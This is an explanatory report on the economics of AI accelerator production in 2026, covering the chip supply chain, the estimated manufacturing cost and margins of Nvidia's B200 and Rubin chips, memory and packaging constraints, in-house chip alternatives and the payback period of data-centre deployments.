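# The economics of frontier AI chip production: margins, fab construction and payback

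## How an AI accelerator is made and who is paid along the way

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Several companies design accelerators, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading ones in its fabs (chip factories), according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI. Data centres run accelerators by the thousand, and AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that run on them.

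Accelerators sell for several times what they cost to make. The estimate in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies that the B200, a recent Nvidia model, sells for about five times its manufacturing cost. Even so, buyers cannot get as many accelerators as they want. In November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, spoke of "demand far exceeding supply" (NDTV Profit, *'Momentum Is Real'*). Microsoft's chief financial officer had told analysts much the same in October (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, called the gap between demand and supply "so big" on the company's second-quarter earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

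In most industries, a price at five times cost would attract new producers until the shortage ended. The supply of accelerators has grown fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, but the shortage has continued. Part of the reason the industry does not build capacity even faster is the number of companies between the person who pays for an AI service and the fab that would have to expand.

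### From design to finished module

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design accelerators, and Broadcom develops custom chips with Google (Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google uses most of its TPUs in its own data centres, so it is both the designer and the buyer of those chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

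Nvidia owns no fabs. It buys manufacturing, memory and packaging from other companies, and has to commit to these purchases years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. About half of the total, $203 billion, falls in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

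The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC is the largest; Samsung and Intel compete with it. A foundry builds many copies of a chip side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts them apart into separate dies. Foundries measure capacity in wafers a month, so the designer buys a number of wafers on a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2. The numbers refer to nanometres, but they label generations, not the size of every feature on the chip (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

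Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. If a wafer has room for 60 dies and 45 of them work, the yield is 75%, and each good die must carry a third more of the wafer's cost than if none had failed. Carpinelli and colleagues count the know-how needed to reach an economic yield among the barriers that protect existing chipmakers, along with the tens of billions of dollars that a leading fab costs. Designers also cannot easily move their orders to another foundry. Wei told analysts in July that a designer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, run test chips and prepare capacity with the foundry.

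Foundries in turn depend on toolmakers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Applied Materials and others sell other equipment. These firms sell to fab owners, so a chip designer that wants more EUV machines making its chips has to persuade a foundry to order them.

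In an accelerator, the processor die sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, using their own fabs, and it is the accelerator's most expensive component. Long-term contracts for memory were the main reason for the latest jump in Nvidia's supply commitments.

Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one module. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A failure here is costly because it can spoil finished memory and working processors together. In July Wei described TSMC's packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed rival packaging methods on the ground that they would let TSMC sell more wafers. Nvidia has since put money into the step itself. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists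 an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, further billions of investment at its competitor SPIL, and a plan for Kinsus to multiply the substrate capacity it sets aside for Nvidia by more than 3.5. (A substrate is the base on which the module sits.)

The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow, and which step is slowest changes over time. In late 2025, Epoch AI judged memory to be perhaps the tightest constraint. Half a year later, Wei was talking about packaging.

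### From module to AI service

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Dell and Supermicro combine the modules with networking, cooling and thousands of cheaper parts to make servers and racks. Nvidia sells much of its output as whole systems, which is one reason a single accelerator has no clear list price.

Most of the racks go to hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies that build their own data centres), mainly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, and smaller clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion. The owner of a data centre adds land, a building, electricity and cooling, then uses the capacity itself, as Meta mostly does, or rents it out. Cloud companies publish prices per accelerator-hour, but large customers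 negotiate contracts that promise a minimum spend in return for dedicated capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the customers. Both rent most of their computing, whereas Google and Meta run their laboratories on machines they own. A laboratory earns its income mainly by charging software developers and businesses by the token (roughly a word of text) and by selling subscriptions to applications such as chatbots.

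More computing can mean more sales at this end of the chain. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone and would have added more with more computing. Outsiders cannot confirm that judgement from Anthropic's accounts, but it fits what buyers of computing say. The newsletter Stratechery quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta keeps building capacity based on what it considers an aggressive assumption, then finds that it could profitably use more.

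### Cost, price and lifetime revenue

Discussions of the accelerator business often fail to distinguish between what the designer pays to have a chip made, what the buyer pays for it, and what the chip earns over its life.

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia does not publish the figure. The estimate covers the accelerator module but not the server or rack around it. It also excludes research and other overheads, but these are too small to explain the chip's price. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion in its latest quarter, 8% of revenue.

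Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had given a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a chip of the B200's generation and later explained that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Gross margin measures the gap between cost and price as the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what a company sold. A chip with a gross margin of 80% sells for five times its cost, and one with a margin of 50% sells for twice its cost. A high price need not deter buyers, because they want computation. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

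An accelerator generates different lifetime revenue for its owner than for the laboratory that rents it. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that renting a gigawatt of computing capacity costs roughly $10 billion a year. If each accelerator and its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment need two kilowatts, a gigawatt supports 500,000 accelerators. Each then brings its owner $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over an assumed five years. Patel reasoned that Anthropic would need to spend about $40 billion on computing to generate $60 billion of extra revenue, which is $1.50 of sales per dollar of rent. At that ratio, a laboratory renting the same accelerator would sell $150,000 of AI services with it over five years.

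The same chip can therefore fairly be described as a $6,400, a $32,000 or a $150,000 item. Subtracting the second figure from the third does not give the profit, because rent has to cover the building, the network and the electricity as well as the chip. Patel put the cost of a whole gigawatt at about $50 billion, or $100,000 per accelerator on the same assumption. His ratio for Anthropic also relied on margins that the press had reported by March, and it left out the computing that the company uses for research and training.

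The rental rate is the least certain number. Patel's figure works out to $2.28 per accelerator-hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives a similar rate of $2.07 for smaller cloud companies, which is expected because both numbers come from the same firm. But Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's own price page, listed $10.17 an hour for on-demand rental in November 2026. Laboratories with long contracts presumably pay much less, but the spread is wide enough to change any estimate of what an accelerator earns.

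Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as fabs, tools, servers and data centres. Running costs, such as electricity and staff, recur for as long as the asset operates. The payback period is how long an asset takes to earn back its purchase price after running costs. An asset's useful life is how many years it earns more than it costs to run, which may differ from the life a company assumes in its accounts.

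Some of the money paid along the chain is scarcity rent, which is income beyond what sellers would need to provide the supply. They earn it because supply cannot yet expand. Who collects it depends partly on how each seller sets its prices. Wei told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive that, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. A foundry that holds its prices down in a shortage leaves part of the rent to the companies that buy its wafers.

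### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

AI companies now state their plans in units of electrical power. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* starts from that goal. A gigawatt of compute means accelerators and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt. The unit is convenient because chip counts are a poor measure of computing capacity when a new accelerator does many times the work of an old one, and because a data centre's power supply limits how many accelerators it can hold. A single accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI reports that by late 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak electricity demand.

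The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips it powers. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. Although capacity is measured in gigawatts, Wei said in January 2026 that the shortage was of chips, and that cloud companies had told him they had planned their power supply five or six years before. Data centres can still be late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity behind schedule.

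### The scale in late 2026

The sums at each stage differ greatly. The TSMC figures below come from the company's October results, which Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) and *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

| Measure | Latest value | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia revenue, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year | Company disclosure (Nvidia) |
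| Data-centre part of that revenue | $107.6 billion, up 110% | Company disclosure (Nvidia) |
| TSMC revenue, July to September 2026 | $46.7 billion, up 41% | Company disclosure (Focus Taiwan) |
| TSMC capex, full year 2026 | $60–64 billion | Company budget (Focus Taiwan) |
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, full year 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, added up by an analyst (Fitzgerald) |

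None of the last three rows covers only AI, since TSMC also makes smartphone chips and Amazon's capex includes warehouses. Even so, the four hyperscalers plan to spend almost twelve times as much this year as TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading accelerators. Nvidia's net income for the latest quarter, $65.3 billion, exceeded TSMC's capex budget for all of 2026. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about twice the $13.84 billion that TSMC spent on fabs, tools and other long-lived assets between July and September.

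## What an accelerator costs to make, and who keeps the margin

### From wafer to working die

A foundry sells whole wafers, so the cost of a processor die depends on how many working dies come off each one:

cost per working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes them on a process called 4NP, a variant of its N5 node, and Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 88 such dies, but only 60 to 65 fit because rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge. With 60 dies and a yield of 60%, 36 dies work and each costs $472. The pair costs $944, close to the $900 that Epoch AI reports.

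Yield falls as dies get bigger. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies that escape is then

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A 60% yield on a die of 8 square centimetres implies a D of 0.064, or one defect for every 16 square centimetres. At that defect rate, 77% of dies half the size would work. A single die of 1,600 square millimetres, if a machine could print one, would yield only 36%, and with 30 to a wafer it would cost about $1,570. Joining two smaller dies is cheaper. Real wafers do somewhat better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

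A poor yield would have little effect on the economics of the B200. Epoch AI puts the yield between 40% and 70%. By the same calculation, the two dies would cost $1,420 at a 40% yield and $810 at 70%. Even $1,420 is less than 5% of a $32,000 selling price.

### The rest of the module

Epoch AI estimates that the whole module costs $6,400 to make. The processor dies account for about a seventh of that, and memory costs three times as much as the dies.

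| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing (the remainder) | about $500 | 8% |

Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values, drew from the ranges many times and added up the results, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. For memory, it used prices of $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 the most likely.

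Packaging was harder to estimate because nobody publishes a price for it. Epoch AI started with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, attributed 70–85% of it to CoWoS, and assigned Nvidia a portion based on its 63–70% share of CoWoS capacity. It then divided the result by the 4.5 to 5 million modules of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Because Nvidia's packages are large and complex, Epoch AI also allowed for them to cost up to 30% more than Nvidia's share of capacity would suggest.

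The least certain part of the production cost is the loss from failed packages, including the dies and memory inside them. If 80% of packages work, Nvidia has to buy five sets of dies and memory for every four modules it sells, which adds $950 to the cost of each module. Epoch AI considers packaging yields from 65% to 95% and estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700 per module.

The module would cost roughly between $5,300, with the best die yield, cheapest memory and best packaging yield, and $8,800, with the worst of each. Both extremes are unlikely, since each would require several independent estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

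At reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, Epoch AI's cost estimate implies a chip-level gross margin of 79–84%. With the highest cost and the lowest price, the margin is still 71%.

### Memory's growing share, and the Rubin generation

Epoch AI estimated component spending across all Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators by multiplying each chip's component costs by its estimated production. By this estimate, memory rose from 52% of spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and processor dies stayed at 13–14%.

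If only the memory costs are wrong, the figure for late 2025 could be from 60% to 67%. If the costs of every component are wrong and the errors compound, the range widens to 54–73%, which overlaps with the equivalent range of 42–62% for early 2024. But an error in memory prices would probably affect both quarters in the same way, so the estimated increase is more reliable than the figure for either quarter.

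The B200's 45% memory share is lower than these shares partly because its estimate lists packaging losses separately. Including the memory lost in packaging raises it to about 57%. Newer chips also carry more memory. The B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), total component spending by the four designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

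Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, began shipping in volume in the quarter to October 2026. Most published "costs" for it are actually prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack with 72 Rubin chips, against about $4 million for the Blackwell equivalent. Morgan Stanley labelled the $7.8 million a bill of materials, but PC Gamer points out that it is what a cloud company pays. The same estimate puts a Rubin chip at $55,000. The figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* imply about $35,000 for a B300.

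There is less evidence on what Nvidia itself pays. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives $4,943 for the high-bandwidth memory on each Rubin chip, or $17 per gigabyte. It gives no source for the estimate, and its memory total for a two-chip board appears to count only one chip's memory. The price per gigabyte is plausible, because it is close to what Epoch AI assumed for the previous memory generation. But the investment bank Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the type Rubin uses, to triple to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Each chip's 288 gigabytes would then cost $15,300.

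A Rubin module would cost roughly $12,000 to make at the lower of these two memory prices and $25,000 at the higher one, if everything except memory costs twice as much as in the B200 and 80% of packages work. We assume the doubling because Rubin's dies come from the more expensive N3 node, but nobody has published evidence for it, so the estimates are mainly useful for seeing how much the cost depends on memory. At a selling price of $55,000, the chip-level margin would be 79% with the cheaper memory and 55% with the more expensive memory. Bernstein expects Nvidia to avoid the lower margin by charging its customers more.

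### Why Nvidia's company margin is lower

Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, several points below the estimate for the B200 alone. The company sells chips together with circuit boards, processors, switches, cables and cooling equipment, much of which it buys from others and resells at a smaller markup. Suppose a $32,000 chip that cost $6,400 comes with $8,000 of other equipment that cost $4,000. The margin is 80% on the chip, 50% on the equipment and 74% on the bundle.

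This dilution is visible in Nvidia's gross margin, which fell from 75.0% to 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. According to the investor newsletter Street Signal (*We wrote this article this week (Aug 20) and lo and behold*, 2026), Nvidia mainly blamed its move from selling boards to selling full Blackwell systems, along with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and related purchase obligations. On revenue of $215.9 billion, the charge accounts for about two percentage points of the fall, and the new product mix and other changes account for the rest.

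Nvidia expects its margin to fall again, to 71–72%, in the quarter ending in January 2027. Its suppliers have raised their prices, but Nvidia had already agreed prices with its customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that it chose to honour those orders and absorb the difference. On forecast revenue of about $130 billion, each point of margin is worth $1.3 billion, so the decline would cost Nvidia roughly $4 billion. Its gross profit would still grow, from about $87 billion to $93 billion. New prices will apply in the following fiscal year, when the company expects a margin of 72–73%.

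Nvidia could recover every extra dollar it pays for memory and still report a lower margin. In Street Signal's example, a 20% rise in the price of the B200's memory adds $576 to the cost of each chip. If Nvidia raises its $35,000 price by $576, it earns the same dollar profit per chip, but its margin falls from 81.7% to about 80.4%. To keep the margin unchanged, Nvidia would need to charge about $3,150 more. A falling margin is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia has lost pricing power while memory is becoming more expensive.

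In August, after reports that server prices would rise by more than 15%, the newsletter also concluded that customers would pay for the more expensive memory. That seems right for orders at the new prices, but Nvidia is paying for it on orders already booked.

### The suppliers' margins inside Nvidia's cost

Much of Nvidia's $6,400 cost is profit for its suppliers. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so on average about a third of what its customers pay covers the direct cost of production. The memory makers earn large margins too. Subtracting these profits gives a rough idea of what the module costs the whole supply chain.

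The margins have to come from the same period as the prices. Epoch AI's B200 estimate uses memory prices from before the steepest increases, so the third quarter of 2025 is a better match than the latest quarter. In that quarter, TSMC's gross margin was 59.5%, and the memory maker SK hynix (2025) reported an operating margin of 47%. The table applies those two percentages to Epoch AI's component costs and divides the packaging losses between dies and memory according to their value.

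| Who is paid | Receives | Own cost | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (dies and packaging) | $2,250 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Memory makers | $3,650 | $1,950 | $1,700 |
| Makers of other parts | $500 | $500 (profit unknown) | – |
| All suppliers | $6,400 | $3,350 | $3,050 |
| Nvidia, at a price of $32,000 | $32,000 | $6,400 | $25,600 |

On this arithmetic, the companies in the supply chain together spend about $3,350 to make a module that sells for $32,000, a combined margin of close to 90%. Nvidia keeps almost nine-tenths of the profit in the table.

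Company-wide margins only approximate the margins on these parts. TSMC's figure also covers phone chips and older nodes, and its packaging may be more or less profitable than its wafers. SK hynix sells ordinary memory and flash storage as well as HBM. Its operating margin is calculated after research and overheads, so its gross margin must be higher and the direct cost of the memory lower than the table shows. The suppliers' costs also include profits made further up the chain, because TSMC's expenses include depreciation on machines that ASML and other toolmakers sold to it at a profit. These last two points suggest that the true cost is below $3,350. A packaging margin well below TSMC's average would raise the estimate by a few hundred dollars at most.

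### Who raises prices and who holds back

The division of profit has shifted since 2025, mainly towards the memory makers. Memory used to be a low-margin commodity, but SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026, compared with 67% for Nvidia in its latest quarter. SK hynix's revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier.

Price rises drove much of this. SK hynix's average selling price for DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, rose by a percentage in the high twenties in a single quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*. HBM prices have risen more slowly because buyers negotiate them in advance. Street Signal cites reports that Samsung and SK hynix raised the price of the type of HBM used in the B200 by nearly 20% for 2026, while other memory became several times more expensive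 that year. If HBM prices triple, as Bernstein forecasts, they would move closer to the rest of the market.

Memory customers have little bargaining power. SK hynix told analysts in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. Its long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company describes these contracts as reflecting market conditions, so they may secure supply without fixing the price.

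TSMC has been more cautious. Wei has assured shareholders and analysts that TSMC will avoid sudden price rises, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before* reports that his reason is business stability. TSMC has room to charge more. If it doubled its prices for the B200's dies and packaging, the module would cost Nvidia about $2,250 more, or 7% of the selling price, and Nvidia's chip-level margin would fall from 80% to 73%.

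TSMC has shown only relative restraint on pricing, since its gross margin rose by almost seven points in a year. If its costs per wafer had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise about 20% to produce that change. Fuller fabs also raise the margin, so the actual price increase was probably smaller. TSMC has a commercial reason to avoid a steep increase, because Apple and Nvidia are reportedly considering Intel for some of their chips in 2028, and higher prices would give them another reason to pay the cost of switching.

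Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, call TSMC's approach a strategic error and argue it could at least demand larger advance payments from its customers. They also think Nvidia charges too little. In May they calculated that a Rubin system cost its buyer $38.1 per watt, hardly more than the $37.4 for its predecessor, Blackwell, although Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. They say the money TSMC and Nvidia forgo goes to cloud companies and AI laboratories, and they estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% within months.

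Nvidia's pricing looks less restrained in Morgan Stanley's figures. The price of a rack rises by 95% between the two generations, while the power of each chip rises by 64%, from 1,400 to 2,300 watts. If rack power rises in the same proportion, the price per watt goes up by nearly a fifth. Nvidia's plan to introduce new prices next year also suggests that the pause Nishball and colleagues described was temporary.

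Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia charges customers of all sizes roughly the same for a GPU, and that GPU prices could attract antitrust attention in a way that memory prices would not. Nvidia has more freedom in pricing the equipment around the chip. Their survey of cloud providers found that a smaller company could pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same Nvidia network switch. Networking is a small part of the cost of a complete system, so even a 94% difference in its cost adds only about 10% to the total. Nvidia also resold the ordinary memory on Blackwell boards for about four times what it paid, a gross margin of about 75%. In Rubin systems that memory comes in its own module, which Nvidia can price separately.

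ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, yet its gross margin was about 51% in 2024, lower than that of its largest customer, TSMC. It could probably charge more. According to Epoch AI, some of SK hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for EUV machines to get more memory, which suggests that the machine's price is a minor concern to them. A higher price would also add little to the cost of an accelerator, because a fab spreads the cost of each machine over several years of wafers.

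### In-house chips as a limit on Nvidia's price

Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own accelerators, but they still pay TSMC, the memory makers and usually a design partner such as Broadcom. If an in-house module costs the same $6,400 to make as a B200, and the partner charges twice that, $12,800, they would pay 60% less than Nvidia's price.

The saving on the whole data centre is much smaller. On Patel's figures it costs $100,000 per accelerator, of which the B200 itself accounts for $32,000. The other $68,000 pays for the building, network, cooling and power equipment, and an in-house chip needs those as well. If it draws the same power and does a fraction r of the work of the Nvidia chip, the two options cost the same per unit of work when

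Nvidia's price + $68,000 = ($12,800 + $68,000) ÷ r

Solving this for different values of r gives the highest price that Nvidia could charge a customer with an in-house alternative.

| Work done by the in-house chip, relative to Nvidia's | Highest price Nvidia could charge |
|---|---|
| 100% | $12,800 |
| 90% | $21,800 |
| 80% | $33,000 |
| 70% | $47,400 |

If Nvidia's chip sells for $32,000 and the in-house chip costs an assumed $12,800, the in-house chip breaks even when it does 81% as much work. Even a free chip would have to do 68% as much. Nvidia can therefore charge far more than a cheaper rival as long as its chips remain moderately better, but it would have to cut its price steeply if the rival caught up. The calculation leaves out the cost of rewriting software and the cost of electricity, which favours the more productive chip. The amount of work the in-house chip does relative to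 Nvidia's also varies between tasks.

Nishball and colleagues judge that alternatives to Nvidia's chips are not yet fully interchangeable with them, especially for the most advanced models. They also report that Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 have made gains in text-generation speed similar to Blackwell's. They attribute some of the fall in Anthropic's costs to software improvements on Trainium, which Anthropic already relies on, at least for serving models to customers.

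Custom chips seem to have done little damage to Nvidia's results so far. Its gross margin in the latest quarter was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and it attributes the coming decline to supply costs. Sales to hyperscalers, the customers most likely to have their own chips, grew by 71% over the year, while sales to its other data-centre customers grew by 195%. This could mean that in-house chips are taking some of the hyperscalers' orders, but it could equally mean that smaller cloud companies are growing quickly from a low base. In the latest quarter, the hyperscalers' purchases grew faster than the others'. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

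The shortage of chip inputs protects Nvidia for now. Cheaper rival chips would force Nvidia's prices down if customers could buy more of them, but in-house chips depend on the same scarce inputs as Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, so an extra Google TPU needed memory that might otherwise have gone into an Nvidia chip. Processor wafers were easier to obtain because the four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity and could outbid makers of phone and computer chips.

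Expensive memory could strengthen the case for in-house designs over time. A hyperscaler that buys HBM for its own chips pays the memory maker's price, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's markup on it. At an 80% margin, the $2,900 of memory in a B200 accounts for $14,500 of the selling price. At Bernstein's forecast price for Rubin's memory, the same markup would add more than $76,000 to the price of each chip. Unless Nvidia accepts a smaller markup on memory, its largest customers will have a stronger reason to switch to their own chips.

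### What gross margin leaves out

Gross margin excludes the costs of designing the chip, writing its software, sales and administration. These costs are currently 8% of Nvidia's revenue. Deducting the same share from the price of a $32,000 B200, about $2,600, lowers its margin from 80% to 72%. Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11 billion next quarter, a similar share of its forecast revenue.

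Nvidia's operating expenses are a small percentage of its revenue because its sales are so large. They grew 57% over the year while revenue doubled. Designing a chip costs much the same whether the company sells a hundred thousand or five million of them, so a smaller competitor has to spend a larger share of its revenue on design. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia spends about $37 billion a year on operating expenses. A rival with the same expenses and a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would spend 79% of its sales on them, which is more than Nvidia's gross margin.

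A hyperscaler needs much less, since it designs for its own data centres and does not support thousands of outside customers. If its chip matched the B200's performance and cost $12,800, it would save $19,200 on each one. At an assumed $2 billion, the design programme would pay for itself after about 104,000 chips. If the chip did only 85% as much work, the saving across the data centre would fall to about $4,200 per chip, and the programme would need almost 480,000 chips to break even.

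## How quickly an accelerator pays for itself, and for how long it earns

A buyer who pays five times what a chip cost to make can still profit if customers rent it at a high enough price for long enough. The simplest test is the payback period:

payback period = installed cost ÷ (hourly rent × 8,760 × utilisation − yearly running cost)

The installed cost includes the accelerator's share of the server, the network and the data centre. Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that a customer pays for. The formula leaves out interest and tax.

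### A worked example

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 B300 accelerators. Morgan Stanley puts the rack at about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware, or $55,600 per accelerator. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says that a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 of these accelerators, or 480 per megawatt. Bernstein puts land, buildings, power equipment and cooling at about $15 billion per gigawatt, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That adds $31,300 per accelerator.

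The example adds $13,100 for network and storage equipment outside the rack, which brings the total to a round $100,000. This allowance may be generous, since SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of the previous model, the GB200, cost $3.9 million including network and storage.

Running costs are small by comparison. Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year, or $2,700 per accelerator, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that staff cost almost nothing. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the cost of operating a rack at $240,000 to $410,000 a year, or $3,300 to $5,700 per accelerator. The example uses $5,000.

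*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives a rent of about $4.00 an hour for a six-year fixed-price contract.

| Item | Per accelerator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rack | $55,600 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $31,300 | Bernstein estimate |
| Outside network, storage and installation | $13,100 | Assumption |
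| **Installed cost** | **$100,000** | Sum |
| Yearly rent at $4.00 an hour and 90% utilisation | $31,500 | Nishball and colleagues' price, assumed utilisation |
| Yearly running cost | $5,000 | Assumption within Wing VC's range |
| **Yearly income after running costs** | **$26,500** | Difference |
| **Payback period** | **3.8 years** | Arithmetic |

Over the six-year contract, the owner earns a return of about 15% a year. In May, Nishball and colleagues calculated 15.6% for a typical five-year GB300 project whose customer pays 15% in advance, so the example is at least close to what the industry expects.

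Estimates of the installed cost differ. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for the GB200 generation at the time, while Nvidia cited $50 billion to $60 billion. Applied to the GB300, those figures would mean $73,000 to $125,000 per accelerator and a payback of 2.7 to 4.7 years.

Patel estimates that a data centre lasts 15 to 20 years, so charging the whole building to one generation of chips also makes the payback look slower than it is. If the owner spreads the building's cost over 15 years, they recover the remaining $68,700 in 2.8 years. On that basis, the owner breaks even over six years at a rent of $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a GB300 to a hyperscaler that owns it at almost the same figure, $2.31 an hour.

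### What renters pay in late 2026

A six-year contract is the cheapest way to rent a GB300. Nishball and colleagues put a one-year contract at $6.75 an hour in July. Customers who want an accelerator immediately, with no commitment, pay even more. The table compares the list prices that the cloud company Nebius introduced on 1 October with market readings for late November. The list prices come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and the market readings come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

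| Accelerator | Nebius list price per hour | Implied market price per hour, 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $9.50 | $10.85 |

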